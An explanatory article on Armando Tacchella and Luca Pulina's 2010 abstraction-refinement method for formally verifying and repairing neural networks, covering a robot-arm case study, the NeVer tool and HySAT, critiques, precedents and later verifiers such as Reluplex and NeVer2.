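# Armando Tacchella on Proving Neural Networks Safe

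## Tacchella's route to neural networks, and what it means to prove one safe

Armando Tacchella is a computer engineer at the University of Genoa who works on automated reasoning, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with programs for carrying out logical proofs. Much of his work applies such programs to machines and their control software. In 2010 he and Luca Pulina published one of the first methods for proving that a trained neural network can never give an output outside set limits. A trained neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Computer scientists call this kind of proof formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every allowed input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

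Muehlhauser (2014) outlines Tacchella's career in *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tacchella took a first degree in computer engineering at Genoa in 1997 and a doctorate there in 2001. In 2007 the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence gave him its Marco Somalvico prize for the best young Italian researcher in AI. The Genoa group's website, *Neural Verification*, now lists him and Pulina as full professors, at Genoa and Sassari respectively, with joint papers on neural networks from 2010 to 2024. Tacchella's background in automated reasoning shows in his approach to neural networks. He told Muehlhauser that a neural network is not "classical" software, but that he and Pulina treat it exactly as such from a formal point of view.

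### The network as a formula

The networks in Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) with one hidden layer. The input layer passes on a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. Each unit in the hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a non-linear activation function. The output unit then takes a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce and adds a constant of its own. With m hidden units, the whole network is

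$$\nu(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}x_i + b_j\Big) + d, \qquad \sigma(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

The activation function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the numbers a, b, c and d until the outputs are close to the examples. The network in the 2010 experiments had six inputs and three hidden units, so it had 25 such numbers. They stay fixed once training stops, so the trained network is an ordinary function, no matter how haphazard the training was. By the Universal Approximation Theorem, an MLP with one such hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if it has enough hidden units.

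### The safety property

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and for neural networks, writing that statement is often the hard part. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of animals. The program is correct if it labels a dog as a dog, but nobody can define mathematically which pictures show dogs, and there would be little need for the network if someone could.

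Pulina and Tacchella chose a property that is easy to write down. Each input has an allowed interval, and together the intervals form a box I. The designer picks a lower limit l and an upper limit h. The network is safe if

$$\forall x \in I:\ \nu(x) \in [l, h]$$

that is, if for every input in the box the output lies between l and h. Their illustrations are the minimum and maximum reach of an industrial robot arm, the lowest and highest percentage of a component in a mixture, and the smallest and largest dose of a drug that a patient may receive. For their experiments they used the first. The network predicts, from the six joint angles of a PUMA 500 arm, where the end of the arm will be along one axis, and the safe range runs from −0.35 to 0.35 metres.

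This is a modest notion of safety, since a network that outputs zero for every input satisfies it but is useless as a predictor. Lindsey Kuper, a computer scientist with no part in the work, called the property "kind of boring" in her blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), because anyone who needs outputs in a certain range can add a last step that clamps them to it. Clamping does guarantee the range, but it can hide errors. If the arm is at 0.1 metres and the network puts it at 0.5, clamping changes the prediction to 0.35, which is within the limits but still wrong by 25 centimetres, and nobody learns of the error. A failed proof can at least identify the input that caused the problem.

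Kuper also pointed out that the position of an arm can be calculated from its joint angles with plain geometry, without any learning. Pulina and Tacchella generated their examples with a simulator that computes it. The arm therefore doesn't show why neural networks are needed, but it is a convenient test case because the network's output can always be compared with the right answer.

### Why a small average error is not enough

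Pulina and Tacchella had 141 examples for the robot-arm network, all with positions inside the safe range. To estimate the error on unseen inputs, they left out one example at a time, trained on the other 140, and compared the network's prediction with the true value. The root mean squared error was 0.024 metres and the largest single error was 0.123 metres, which they describe as very satisfactory for this kind of application. Someone who added the largest error to the edge of the safe range might expect outputs of at most 0.473 metres, but their verification tool found an input that pushed the output beyond 0.55 metres.

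An average over 141 points describes the network near those points, but much of a six-dimensional box lies elsewhere. Trying just three settings of each joint would take 3⁶ = 729 tests.

More tests give stronger evidence. If an engineer draws a million inputs at random from the box and every output is within the limits, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the inputs that break the limits fill less than about three millionths of the box. That would be enough for many purposes, but such inputs may still exist, and the machine may spend its operating time in the small region that contains them. Pulina and Tacchella make the same point when they say that sampling, as in earlier work by Schumann, Gupta and Nelson on neural controllers, can give only a "probabilistic guarantee".

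### The trouble with the logistic function

A proof that covers infinitely many inputs has to work on the formula itself. One algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves only addition, multiplication and comparison. The logistic function contains an exponential, so that algorithm does not cover it. Pulina and Tacchella wrote that the theories needed to handle such functions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question in them correctly in finite time. Tacchella said much the same to Muehlhauser four years later.

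That claim was too strong. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) explain that real arithmetic with both the exponential and the sine function, along with a couple of constants, is undecidable. Whether it is decidable with the exponential alone is known as Tarski's exponential function problem, which had been open since the 1950s when they wrote. They proved that verifying networks of any depth that use the logistic function, together with three other activation functions, is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

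For networks with a single hidden layer, the only kind in the 2010 paper, there was better news. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, proved that the question is decidable when the inputs range over a box, under a mild condition on the numbers involved. The trick is a change of variables. Suppose the weights are whole numbers (rescaling the inputs takes care of fractions), and write zᵢ for e^(−xᵢ). Then

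$$e^{-(a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n + b)} = z_1^{a_1}\cdots z_n^{a_n}\,e^{-b}$$

so each hidden unit becomes a fraction built from powers of the z's, and the exponential is gone. The box of allowed x's becomes a box of allowed z's, and the old algorithm for real arithmetic applies. The mild condition is that e^b and the corners of the new box be rational numbers. An ordinary trained network will rarely meet it exactly, but Ivanov and colleagues note that an arbitrarily small change to its parameters is enough. A second hidden layer defeats the trick, because the outputs of the first layer then end up inside an exponential themselves.

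None of this would have given Pulina and Tacchella a usable tool. Their second reason for avoiding exact reasoning still holds: even with rational approximations, the computation might be prohibitive for realistic networks. Ivanov and colleagues also computed approximations for their experiments instead of running the algorithm behind their own theorem.

### Over-approximation and SMT solvers

The solution is to prove something about a simpler model, called an over-approximation, whose possible outputs include all those of the real network. If every output of the model lies between l and h, so does every output of the network.

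The crudest example forgets everything about the logistic function except that its value lies between 0 and 1. Take a network with two hidden units,

$$\nu(x) = 0.4\,\sigma(y_1) - 0.3\,\sigma(y_2) + 0.05$$

where y₁ and y₂ are the two weighted sums. Whatever the input, the output cannot fall below −0.25 (first unit at 0, second at 1) or rise above 0.45 (the reverse). If the limits are ±0.5, that is already a complete proof. If they are ±0.35, the model contains a violation, with the first unit near 1 and the second near 0. But perhaps no input produces that combination. If the two units happen to have identical weights and biases, they always agree, the formula shrinks to 0.1σ(y₁) + 0.05, and the output never exceeds 0.15. The violation is then a spurious counterexample, one that exists in the model and not in the network, and the remedy is a more precise model. In the usual terms the approach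 is sound, since it never calls an unsafe network safe, but it is not complete: Tacchella acknowledged to Muehlhauser that the series of ever finer models might never end.

Realistic cases need a better model than this one and more bookkeeping than anyone would do by hand. That is the job of an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, illustrate how it works with three constraints:

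- x ≥ y
- y > 0 or x > 0
- y ≤ 0

The solver first sets the arithmetic aside. It labels the first inequality A and the next two B and C, and treats the last as "not B", since it is the opposite of B. This leaves a purely logical problem, which is to satisfy A, and B or C, and not B. One answer is to make A and C true and B false. A second component then checks whether any numbers satisfy x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0 together, and x = 1 and y = 0 do. If the inequalities had conflicted, this component would have returned the conflict as a new constraint, and the logical search would have resumed. The process ends when the solver finds a solution or establishes that there is none.

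To verify a property, the solver searches for a violation. The constraints describe the approximate network and the box of inputs, and require the output to be below l or above h. If no solution exists, the property holds. If the solver finds one, it has to be tried on the real network. Pulina and Tacchella used a solver called HySAT and built a program around it called NeVer, which automatically refines the approximation whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious.

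### Who came first

Pulina and Tacchella believed they were the first to investigate "formal verification of a functional Machine Learning technique". The closest work they knew was a series of papers by Diana Gordon. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) sought efficient ways to check that a software agent still meets its required properties after it has learned something new, and Pulina and Tacchella took the word "repair" from her. Her results did not apply to MLPs because her agents move between discrete states, while an MLP has no states and works on continuous quantities. They set aside the statistical work on neural controllers because it did not use formal methods.

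Their references omit Thrun (1994), who had proved statements about a trained network of logistic units sixteen years earlier, also for a robot arm, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. The arm stood on a table that it could hit, and Thrun wanted rules of the form "if the joint angles lie in this box, the position is safe". To prove a rule, he attached an interval to every unit in the network, assumed the output was unsafe, and tightened the intervals with linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints). If the assumption led to a contradiction, the rule held for every point in the box. About 11 rules were enough to classify half of all joint configurations as safe or unsafe, but 10,000 rules still classified only 84.4 per cent, because the boxes had to become very small near the boundary.

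Aviation supplied another precedent. Radoslaw Zakrzewski worked on aircraft fuel gauges, where a compact network could replace an unwieldy look-up table if the authorities would certify it. His patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, has a priority date of December 1999 in the European Patent Office's *EP 1250648 B1* (2003). It rests on the observation that training may be unpredictable while a trained network is as deterministic as any table. Zakrzewski divides the input box into small cells and evaluates the network at their corners. He then computes a constant K that limits how fast the output can change:

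$$|\nu(v) - \nu(z)| \le K\,\lVert v - z\rVert$$

If K is 2 and a point lies within 0.01 of a corner, its output is within 0.02 of the value at that corner. The lowest and highest bounds over all the cells hold for the entire box, which is the 2010 safety property. A similar limit on how fast the slope changes, in effect a bound on second derivatives, guarantees that the network stays within a known distance of the table it replaces. Zakrzewski (2001) presented this error guarantee to neural-network researchers in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*. The drawback is the number of cells, because six inputs with a hundred steps each make a trillion.

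In April 2009, de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder published *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*. They wanted to find the largest output of a one-hidden-layer network over a box of inputs, because a program that learns by trial and error has to pick the action with the highest predicted reward. Their algorithm computes guaranteed bounds on the output over a box, discards the box if it cannot contain the maximum, and otherwise splits it and tries again. Finding the largest and smallest outputs this way also shows whether every output lies between l and h.

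If formal verification means a proof for every allowed input, Pulina and Tacchella were not the first. The 2018 survey dates the first rigorous attempts, including Zakrzewski's, to the early 2000s. It also calls the 2010 paper "seminal", but Pulina and Tacchella wrote the survey with two others, so that praise should count for less. The dating is better evidence because it goes against their own earlier claim.

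Kuper had no such stake. She was looking for work on verifying neural networks, and Pulina and Tacchella's was the first relevant paper she found in the software verification literature. In a second post that year, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), she called it the earliest serious attempt she had found to verify neural networks with an SMT solver. This narrower claim fits the record. Thrun used linear programming, Zakrzewski a grid, and de Weerdt and colleagues a search of their own design. Pulina and Tacchella translated the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver and proved that the translation can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real violation. They also added these spurious counterexamples to the training data to produce a safer network, and none of the three earlier methods did anything similar.

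## The 2010 method for proving and repairing a network

### From a curve to a staircase

Pulina and Tacchella build their over-approximation by making two changes to the network. They replace numbers with intervals, so an input of 0.3 might become the range from 0.2 to 0.4. They also replace the logistic curve with a staircase, because a solver for linear arithmetic can handle steps but not exponentials.

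Intervals pass through the weighted sums easily. If x lies in [0.2, 0.4], then 2x lies in [0.4, 0.8] and −x in [−0.4, −0.2]. The staircase depends on a step width p. Write ⌊y⌋ₚ for the largest multiple of p that is not above y. When a unit's weighted sum lies between yₐ and y_b, the model gives its output as

$$\tilde\sigma_p([y_a, y_b]) = \Big[\sigma(\lfloor y_a\rfloor_p),\ \ \sigma(\lfloor y_b\rfloor_p) + \frac{p}{4}\Big]$$

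The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over a distance p. Adding p/4 at the upper end makes up for the rounding. The lower end needs no correction, since rounding down can only lower the value. Near the two flat ends of the curve, the model uses the fixed ranges [0, p/4] and [1 − p/4, 1].

If a unit's weighted sum lies in [0.2, 0.6], its true output lies between σ(0.2) ≈ 0.550 and σ(0.6) ≈ 0.646. With p = 0.5, the lower end rounds down to 0 and the upper end to 0.5, so the model's range is σ(0) = 0.500 to σ(0.5) + 0.125 ≈ 0.747. With p = 0.1, both ends are already multiples of p, and the model's range is 0.550 to 0.671.

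A smaller p does not always give a range inside the old one, although Pulina and Tacchella state that it does. At a sum of exactly 0.5, for example, reducing p from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the lower end down from 0.622 to 0.611. The safety proof does not depend on this claim. The important property is that neither end is ever off by more than p/4. Across the network, the steps can push each end of the output range out by at most p/4 times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. For the two-unit example with weights 0.4 and −0.3, this limit is 0.0875 when p = 0.5.

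If the model is safe, so is the network, because each operation in the model produces an interval containing every value the real operation could produce. This still holds when the operations are chained.

### The loop

NeVer works as follows:

1. Train the network and choose a starting value of p.
2. Build the model for the current p.
3. Ask the solver, HySAT, for intervals of inputs whose output range in the model goes below l or above h. If there are none, report "safe" and stop.
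4. If HySAT finds some, take the midpoint of each interval and run the real network on that point. If the output breaks the limits, report "unsafe" and stop.
5. Otherwise treat the counterexample as spurious, divide p by a fixed refinement rate, and go back to step 2.

Both verdicts are trustworthy because NeVer reports "safe" only when the over-approximation contains no violation, and "unsafe" only when an actual input causes one. The midpoint test can miss a real violation elsewhere in the interval, but NeVer then refines the model and searches again, which takes time but never produces a false "safe".

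The method may never produce a verdict. Suppose the network's highest output is exactly h. The network is safe, but the model slightly overshoots h at every value of p, so HySAT keeps finding violations and the real network keeps passing the test. The loop then runs until the computer runs out of time or memory.

The method resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for checking hardware and software designs. In that technique, the program examines a spurious counterexample to find which part of the model produced it, then refines that part. NeVer has only one number to adjust, p. Dividing p narrows the steps in every unit and along the whole curve, whichever unit caused the spurious counterexample. Pulina and Tacchella call their refinement "triggered" because it is "not guided by the counterexample, but just caused by it". *Safety Analysis of Deep Neural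 Networks* (2021), in which Dario Guidotti described his doctoral research at Genoa, still listed guided refinement among the group's plans.

### The robot arm

For the robot-arm network, Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove limits of ±0.35 metres. They started with p = 0.5 and a refinement rate of 1.1, widened the limits whenever NeVer found a real violation, and then tried to tighten them again.

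| Limits (m) | Verdict | Loops | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 metres, about 64 per cent wider than the one they wanted. The network's output does exceed 0.55 metres, so the approximation accounts for at most 2.5 centimetres of the excess.

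NeVer spends its time on the difficult cases near the true limit. At ±0.575, it had to divide p by 1.1 ten times, down to about 0.19, before the proof succeeded. The midpoint test is also a weak way to find violations. In the run at ±0.35, the network had outputs well beyond 0.35, but NeVer tried seven harmless midpoints before it found a violation.

Starting with a small p would avoid the repeated refinements, but it is far too expensive. Pulina and Tacchella timed HySAT on the easy limits of ±0.65, where the coarsest model is already good enough:

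| p | HySAT time (s) | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 599 | 2,501 |
| 0.05 | 30.26 | 5,273 | 29,322 |
| 0.005 | 96,116 | 50,774 | 443,400 |

The last run took about 27 hours to produce the same result that the first produced in a fraction of a second. Growth on this scale is expected, because ten times as many steps in each of three units makes a thousand times as many combinations of steps. With thirty units, the same refinement would multiply the combinations by 10³⁰. A solver can rule out most combinations without trying each one, but it would still have to rule out a great many.

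### Repair by retraining

An engineer can't repair an unsafe network by correcting a faulty line of code. Pulina and Tacchella proposed using the spurious counterexamples, which the loop produces anyway. These are inputs at which the network would break the limits if it were a little less precise. They suspected that the real network would be weak at these inputs too, and that adding them to the training examples would help.

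They first tried this using the simulator to supply the true positions. The first spurious counterexample from the check at ±0.575 was a set of joint angles for which the network's output was 0.484 metres, when the arm was really at 0.17. They added this point with its true position to the examples and trained a new network, for which NeVer could prove ±0.40. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one random point and its true position added instead. The tightest ranges for these were between ±0.47 and ±0.60. They then repeated both steps, starting from the enlarged set of examples. Adding a second counterexample reduced the proved range to ±0.355, while the ranges for ten new comparison networks were between ±0.40 and ±0.56.

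Two extra examples almost closed the gap. If the chosen points had been no better than random ones, the repaired network would have come first out of eleven twice in a row only once in 121 tries. That is decent evidence that the chosen points were better, at least for a single robot arm, but it is less clear why they were. The first point was spurious only with respect to ±0.575, and was a real violation of the ±0.35 they wanted, with an error of 31 centimetres. It is hardly surprising that correcting such an error helps more than adding a random point. A fairer control would have been a point found by searching directly for the network's most extreme outputs.

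Most users also have no simulator, since they train a network because they do not know the function. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty with retraining on counterexamples, which requires correct answers for them and may mean collecting more data. Pulina and Tacchella's automated version avoids this by using the network's own output as the answer. At a spurious counterexample, that output is within the limits by definition, so the new example pulls the next network towards a permitted value in a suspect region.

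In this version, NeVer retrains the network and reduces p on each loop. It proved limits of ±0.45 metres, where the original network had failed, in three loops and about three seconds. At ±0.425 it still found a real violation. The evidence for the automated version is much weaker than for repair with a simulator, because Pulina and Tacchella report no random controls for it and a single random point with its true answer had already given ±0.47.

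They acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation of why spurious counterexamples are so informative. They also report that after they retrained a network with a single added example, NeVer sometimes could not confirm limits that it had proved before. Every retrained network therefore needs a new proof from scratch.

Pulina and Tacchella also tried repair with p fixed at 0.5, which took 36 loops and 59 seconds to reach ±0.45. By then the added points came to about a quarter of the original data, and they warned of "a high risk of overfitting", in which a network matches its training examples closely but does badly elsewhere. In 2014 Tacchella told Muehlhauser that repair does carry this danger, but that "we controlled for that possibility, and it never occurred in our experiments". The two statements are compatible, but readers of the 2010 paper cannot check whether repair caused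 overfitting, because it gives no prediction error for any repaired network. That figure matters because a tighter range can come from a network that has become less accurate.

### Kuper's objections

Kuper first complained that three hidden units and 141 examples were tiny by the standards of 2016, when an introductory exercise in digit recognition used 60,000 examples. She is right, and the HySAT timings support her. She also doubted that repair would ever be practical for networks that take days or weeks to train, because the loop repeatedly calls the training procedure. Eleven loops at a week each would take two and a half months. Even for the robot arm, training took 7.31 of the 9.50 seconds that NeVer spent on ±0.35 with repair switched on. Kuper herself gave the best available reply, which is that verification without repair would still be valuable for slow-to-train networks.

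Her suggestion of clamping the output works for a network of any size and is good enough if only the range matters, as with a maximum dose. Where accuracy matters too, clamping can hide bad predictions, such as the one that the search for a proof exposed in the first counterexample. Clamping would have changed that output from 0.484 metres to 0.35, which is still 18 centimetres from the true position and a larger error than any in the cross-validation. Tacchella similarly told Muehlhauser that counterexamples show users the "points of failure", and that users can then collect more data around them.

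Kuper's point that plain geometry gives the arm's position counts in favour of the repair experiment, since nobody could have known that the network was 31 centimetres out without the true positions. But because the experiment relied on those positions, most users could not reproduce the ±0.355 result, and ±0.45 is the fairer figure to quote. Kuper also noted that Pulina and Tacchella's 2011 follow-up paper used a function from joint positions and velocities to forces and torques, which looks much harder to work out by hand.

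### Repair after 2010

By 2019 the group had moved away from retraining. In *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues including Pulina and Tacchella (2019) turned to convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them. Their method keeps the filters fixed and replaces the layers after them with simple linear classifiers. Guidotti and Leofante give the details in a workshop version of the work, *Repair of Convolutional Neural Networks using Convex Optimization*. For handwritten digits, the replacement cut the number of weights to adjust from about 405,000 to 8,000, and accuracy rose from 97.1 to 98.7 per cent.

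They then took an adversarial example, an image with small changes that make the classifier mislabel it, and looked for the smallest correction to the weights. If xⱼ are the outputs of the filters for that image, wᵢⱼ the weights and yᵢ the correct scores for each class, the problem is

$$\min \sum_{i,j} |\gamma_{ij}| + \sum_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big|\sum_j (w_{ij} + \gamma_{ij})\,x_j - y_i\Big| \le \delta_i$$

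where γ is the change to the weights and δ the error that remains. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without retraining anything. On the digits, a correction for one image also fixed at least 20 per cent of the other adversarial images. On colour photographs the improvement was slight. New attacks on the repaired classifiers still worked, and the original networks withstood attacks better than the repaired ones. The constraint also concerns only the chosen image, and even there it allows some error, whereas NeVer proves something about every input in a box.

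Boetius, Leue and Sutter supplied part of the missing theory in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), where they asked whether the cycle of finding and removing violations must end. They treat repair as the search for the best-performing network subject to infinitely many constraints, one for each input. The algorithm works with a finite list of these constraints. It finds the best network for the current list, looks for an input that this network gets wrong, adds the constraint for that input, and repeats.

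Whether repair succeeds can depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. One of their examples has a single adjustable number θ. The output is θ − x, the input x lies between 0 and 1, the output must never be negative, and θ should be as small as possible. The answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation gives x = 1, so one repair is enough. But a verifier that returns any violation might give x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest input, so θ never gets past 1/2.

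Boetius and colleagues proved that the process ends for linear models and single neurons if the verifier always returns the worst violation, because a worst input can always be found at a corner of the box and a box has finitely many corners. They found a case where the process never ends for neural networks with unbounded inputs, but they could not settle the question for networks with bounded inputs, such as the robot arm's. In their experiments, verifiers that stop at the first violation caused no trouble and were usually faster on the larger networks.

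None of this explains the 2010 results, because Boetius and colleagues assume that each repair removes the violations on the list. Pulina and Tacchella only add a point to the training data, which does not force the new network to get it right. The points they add are also spurious counterexamples rather than real violations. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) proved that repair always terminates for one kind of learned controller, which assigns one of finitely many actions to each of finitely many cells.

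Another way to get a guarantee is to use the bounds during the repair. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) aim to make classifiers give the same verdict on people who differ in attributes such as gender or age but at most slightly in everything else. For each person in a chosen set, they compute intervals that contain everything the network's earlier layers can produce for all such similar people. They train those layers to shrink the intervals, then use a solver to choose new weights for the last layer so that the verdict cannot change within the intervals. Retraining on sampled pairs of people cannot guarantee this even for the pairs in the sample. The guarantee covers only the chosen people and those similar to them, but fairness also improved across the whole input space, by 93 per cent on average, against 73 per cent for the best earlier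 method.

Repair of this kind may be harder in principle than verifying whether all inputs are safe, because it involves determining whether any change to the weights would make them all safe, and each candidate change raises its own verification problem. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, worked out upper limits on the difficulty for networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. The limit is lower when the new weights come from a finite grid than when they can be any real numbers. Wurm conjectures that both limits are exact but has not proved it. Repair tools commonly search over real numbers and then round the result, which in Wurm's analysis turns one problem into another.

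## From three hidden units to deep networks

In Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 tests, HySAT took 27 hours to check a network with three hidden units using the finest staircase. They then looked for a better solver, comparing general-purpose SMT solvers in 2011 and again, more extensively, in 2012 (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012). They translated networks and properties into linear constraints, as NeVer does, and ran different solvers on them. The networks had up to 20 hidden units, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021). Yices did best, but the approach still scaled poorly.

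Later authors often cite 20 units as the limit of this kind of verification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), for example, puts the limit of earlier dedicated tools at one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. A faster solver helps little when the work grows exponentially with the number of units. If each extra unit multiplies the work by ten, a solver a thousand times faster can handle only three more units.

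The 2012 paper also added new properties, including local safety. The 2010 property sets one pair of limits for the whole box of inputs. Local safety concerns a small region around a chosen input x*, where the output must stay close to a chosen value y*. In its simplest form, it requires that

$$\forall x:\ \max_i |x_i - x^*_i| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |\nu(x) - y^*| \le \delta$$

If y* is the right answer at x*, a network that outputs zero everywhere no longer passes automatically. The drawback is that the regions checked cover little of the input box. With six inputs, a region one tenth as wide as the box in every direction fills a millionth of it. Regions of that size around all 141 robot-arm examples would cover at most 0.014 per cent of the box.

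Katz and colleagues verified much larger networks by using ReLU as the activation function. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so it needs no staircase approximation. Their solver, Reluplex, adjusts values step by step to satisfy the constraints, and treats the two pieces as separate cases only when that fails. They used it to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which are prototypes for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft and have 300 ReLUs each.

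### Pruning before the proof

The Genoa group tried making the network smaller. In *Verification of Neural Networks: Enhancing Scalability through Pruning*, Guidotti, Leofante, Pulina and Tacchella (2020) tested two methods. Neuron pruning trains the network with a penalty that pushes the scaling factors of its hidden units towards zero, deletes the units with the smallest factors, and retrains the network. Weight pruning keeps the units but sets the smallest weights to zero, then trains the network further.

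They used networks with three hidden layers and either 112 or 224 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. For each network they chose 20 images and asked whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could change the label. They gave three verifiers ten minutes for each problem. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. MIPVerify turns the question into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. ERAN first computes an over-approximation, then uses the same kind of optimisation. Marabou had 19 problems per network and the others had 20 each, for a total of 236 across the four networks.

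| Pruning | Solved after neuron pruning | Solved after weight pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Light (25% of units or 50% of weights) | 18 | 7 |
| Medium (50% of units or 70% of weights) | 68 | 12 |
| Heavy (75–80% of units or 90% of weights) | 201 | 62 |

These totals count both proofs and cases where a verifier found a change that fools the network, but the difference is still large. Guidotti and colleagues attribute the advantage of neuron pruning to how the verifiers work. Each ReLU adds variables and constraints that disappear when the unit is deleted, whereas deleting a weight mostly just reduces the arithmetic.

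Training with the strongest penalty let the verifiers solve 151 problems even when nothing was deleted. Guidotti and colleagues think this training left many units with only zero-weight connections, so MIPVerify and ERAN could drop them. Much of the benefit of heavy neuron pruning may therefore come from the training that precedes it.

Heavy neuron pruning reduced accuracy on digits from 98.2 to 95.1 per cent for the smaller network and from 98.5 to 96.3 per cent for the larger one. On clothing the losses were 4.0 and 2.4 percentage points. Guidotti and colleagues do not consider these differences substantial, but the smaller digit network made nearly three times as many errors as before. Its robustness score under a standard attack also fell from 0.322 to 0.170, so pruning made it easier to fool as well as easier to verify. Medium neuron pruning gave a better trade-off for the smaller networks,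 where 67 of 118 problems were solved and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. For the larger networks, only one of 118 problems was solved.

Any resulting proof covers only the pruned network, because the original has different weights and may respond differently to the same input. Engineers who want the guarantee must either install the pruned version or also prove that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than some tolerance t. In the second case, if the pruned network's output stays between l + t and h − t, the original's stays between l and h. In 2018, Leofante and colleagues described proofs of equivalence between networks as mostly unexplored.

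### Star sets

The group's current tool works on ReLU networks without shrinking them first. In *NeVer2* (2024), Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, describe a program that lets users draw a network as a row of blocks, train it, attach properties and start the verification with a button. They designed it for engineers with little or no experience of verification. The Python library pyNeVer does the verification behind the interface. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella had presented a prototype in 2020 under a title that included "learning, verification and repair", but the 2024 title omits repair.

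To prove something about every input, pyNeVer tracks the whole set of values that each layer can produce. It describes such a set as a star, which has a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are directions, and linear constraints on how far to go in each direction:

$$\{\,c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\}$$

A linear layer multiplies by a matrix A and adds a vector b, so the new centre is Ac + b, the new directions are AV, and the constraints on α stay the same. This step is exact, whereas intervals would introduce slack.

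For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes the three sums 2x + 1, x − 3 and x + 2. The star has centre (1, −3, 2) and a single direction (2, 1, 1), with α between −1 and 1. The network then applies a ReLU to each sum. The third sum lies between 1 and 3, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second lies between −4 and −2, so its ReLU turns it into zero. The first lies between −1 and 3 and can have either sign, so no single linear rule describes what its ReLU does.

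pyNeVer therefore splits the star where 2α + 1 = 0:

- For α between −1 and −½, the first value becomes zero. The new star has centre (0, 0, 2) and direction (0, 0, 1).
- For α between −½ and 1, the first value stays as it is. The new star has centre (1, 0, 2) and direction (2, 0, 1).

Together the two stars contain exactly the values that the layer can produce. But each star then passes through the remaining units and layers, where it may split again, so k successive splits can produce 2ᵏ stars. A layer of 256 units could in principle produce about 10⁷⁷ stars, although many combinations of signs may be impossible and units with a fixed sign cause no split. Urban and Miné report similar behaviour in MIPVerify, whose running time depended much more on the number of ReLUs with an undetermined sign than on the total number.

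NeVer2 has three modes for dealing with this growth. The complete mode makes every split and gives an exact answer if it finishes, but it may not finish in a reasonable time.

The over-approximate mode never splits. When a sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, it replaces the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

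In the example, l is −1 and u is 3, so at z = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75, although the real output is 0. The method still uses only one star, but each uncertain unit adds a variable to it, which makes the linear programs that compute the bounds larger. As with any over-approximation, a "safe" verdict is reliable, but a reported violation may not be real.

The mixed mode splits on the unit with the widest bounds in each layer and uses triangles for the rest. Demarchi and colleagues describe the resulting growth as quadratic in the number of layers, but if every star can split once per layer, the number of stars can double at each layer. That would still be manageable for the ACAS Xu networks, whose six hidden layers would give at most 64 stars.

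### NeVer2 against other verifiers

Like NeVer, these verifiers search for a violation. For local robustness around an input x̂ with output ŷ, the question is whether

$$\exists x, y:\ \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ y = \nu(x) \ \wedge\ \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert_\infty \ge \delta$$

where the norm is the largest difference in any coordinate. All three conditions must hold together. Demarchi and colleagues print an implication in place of the last "and", which must be a slip, because any x far from x̂ would then satisfy the formula.

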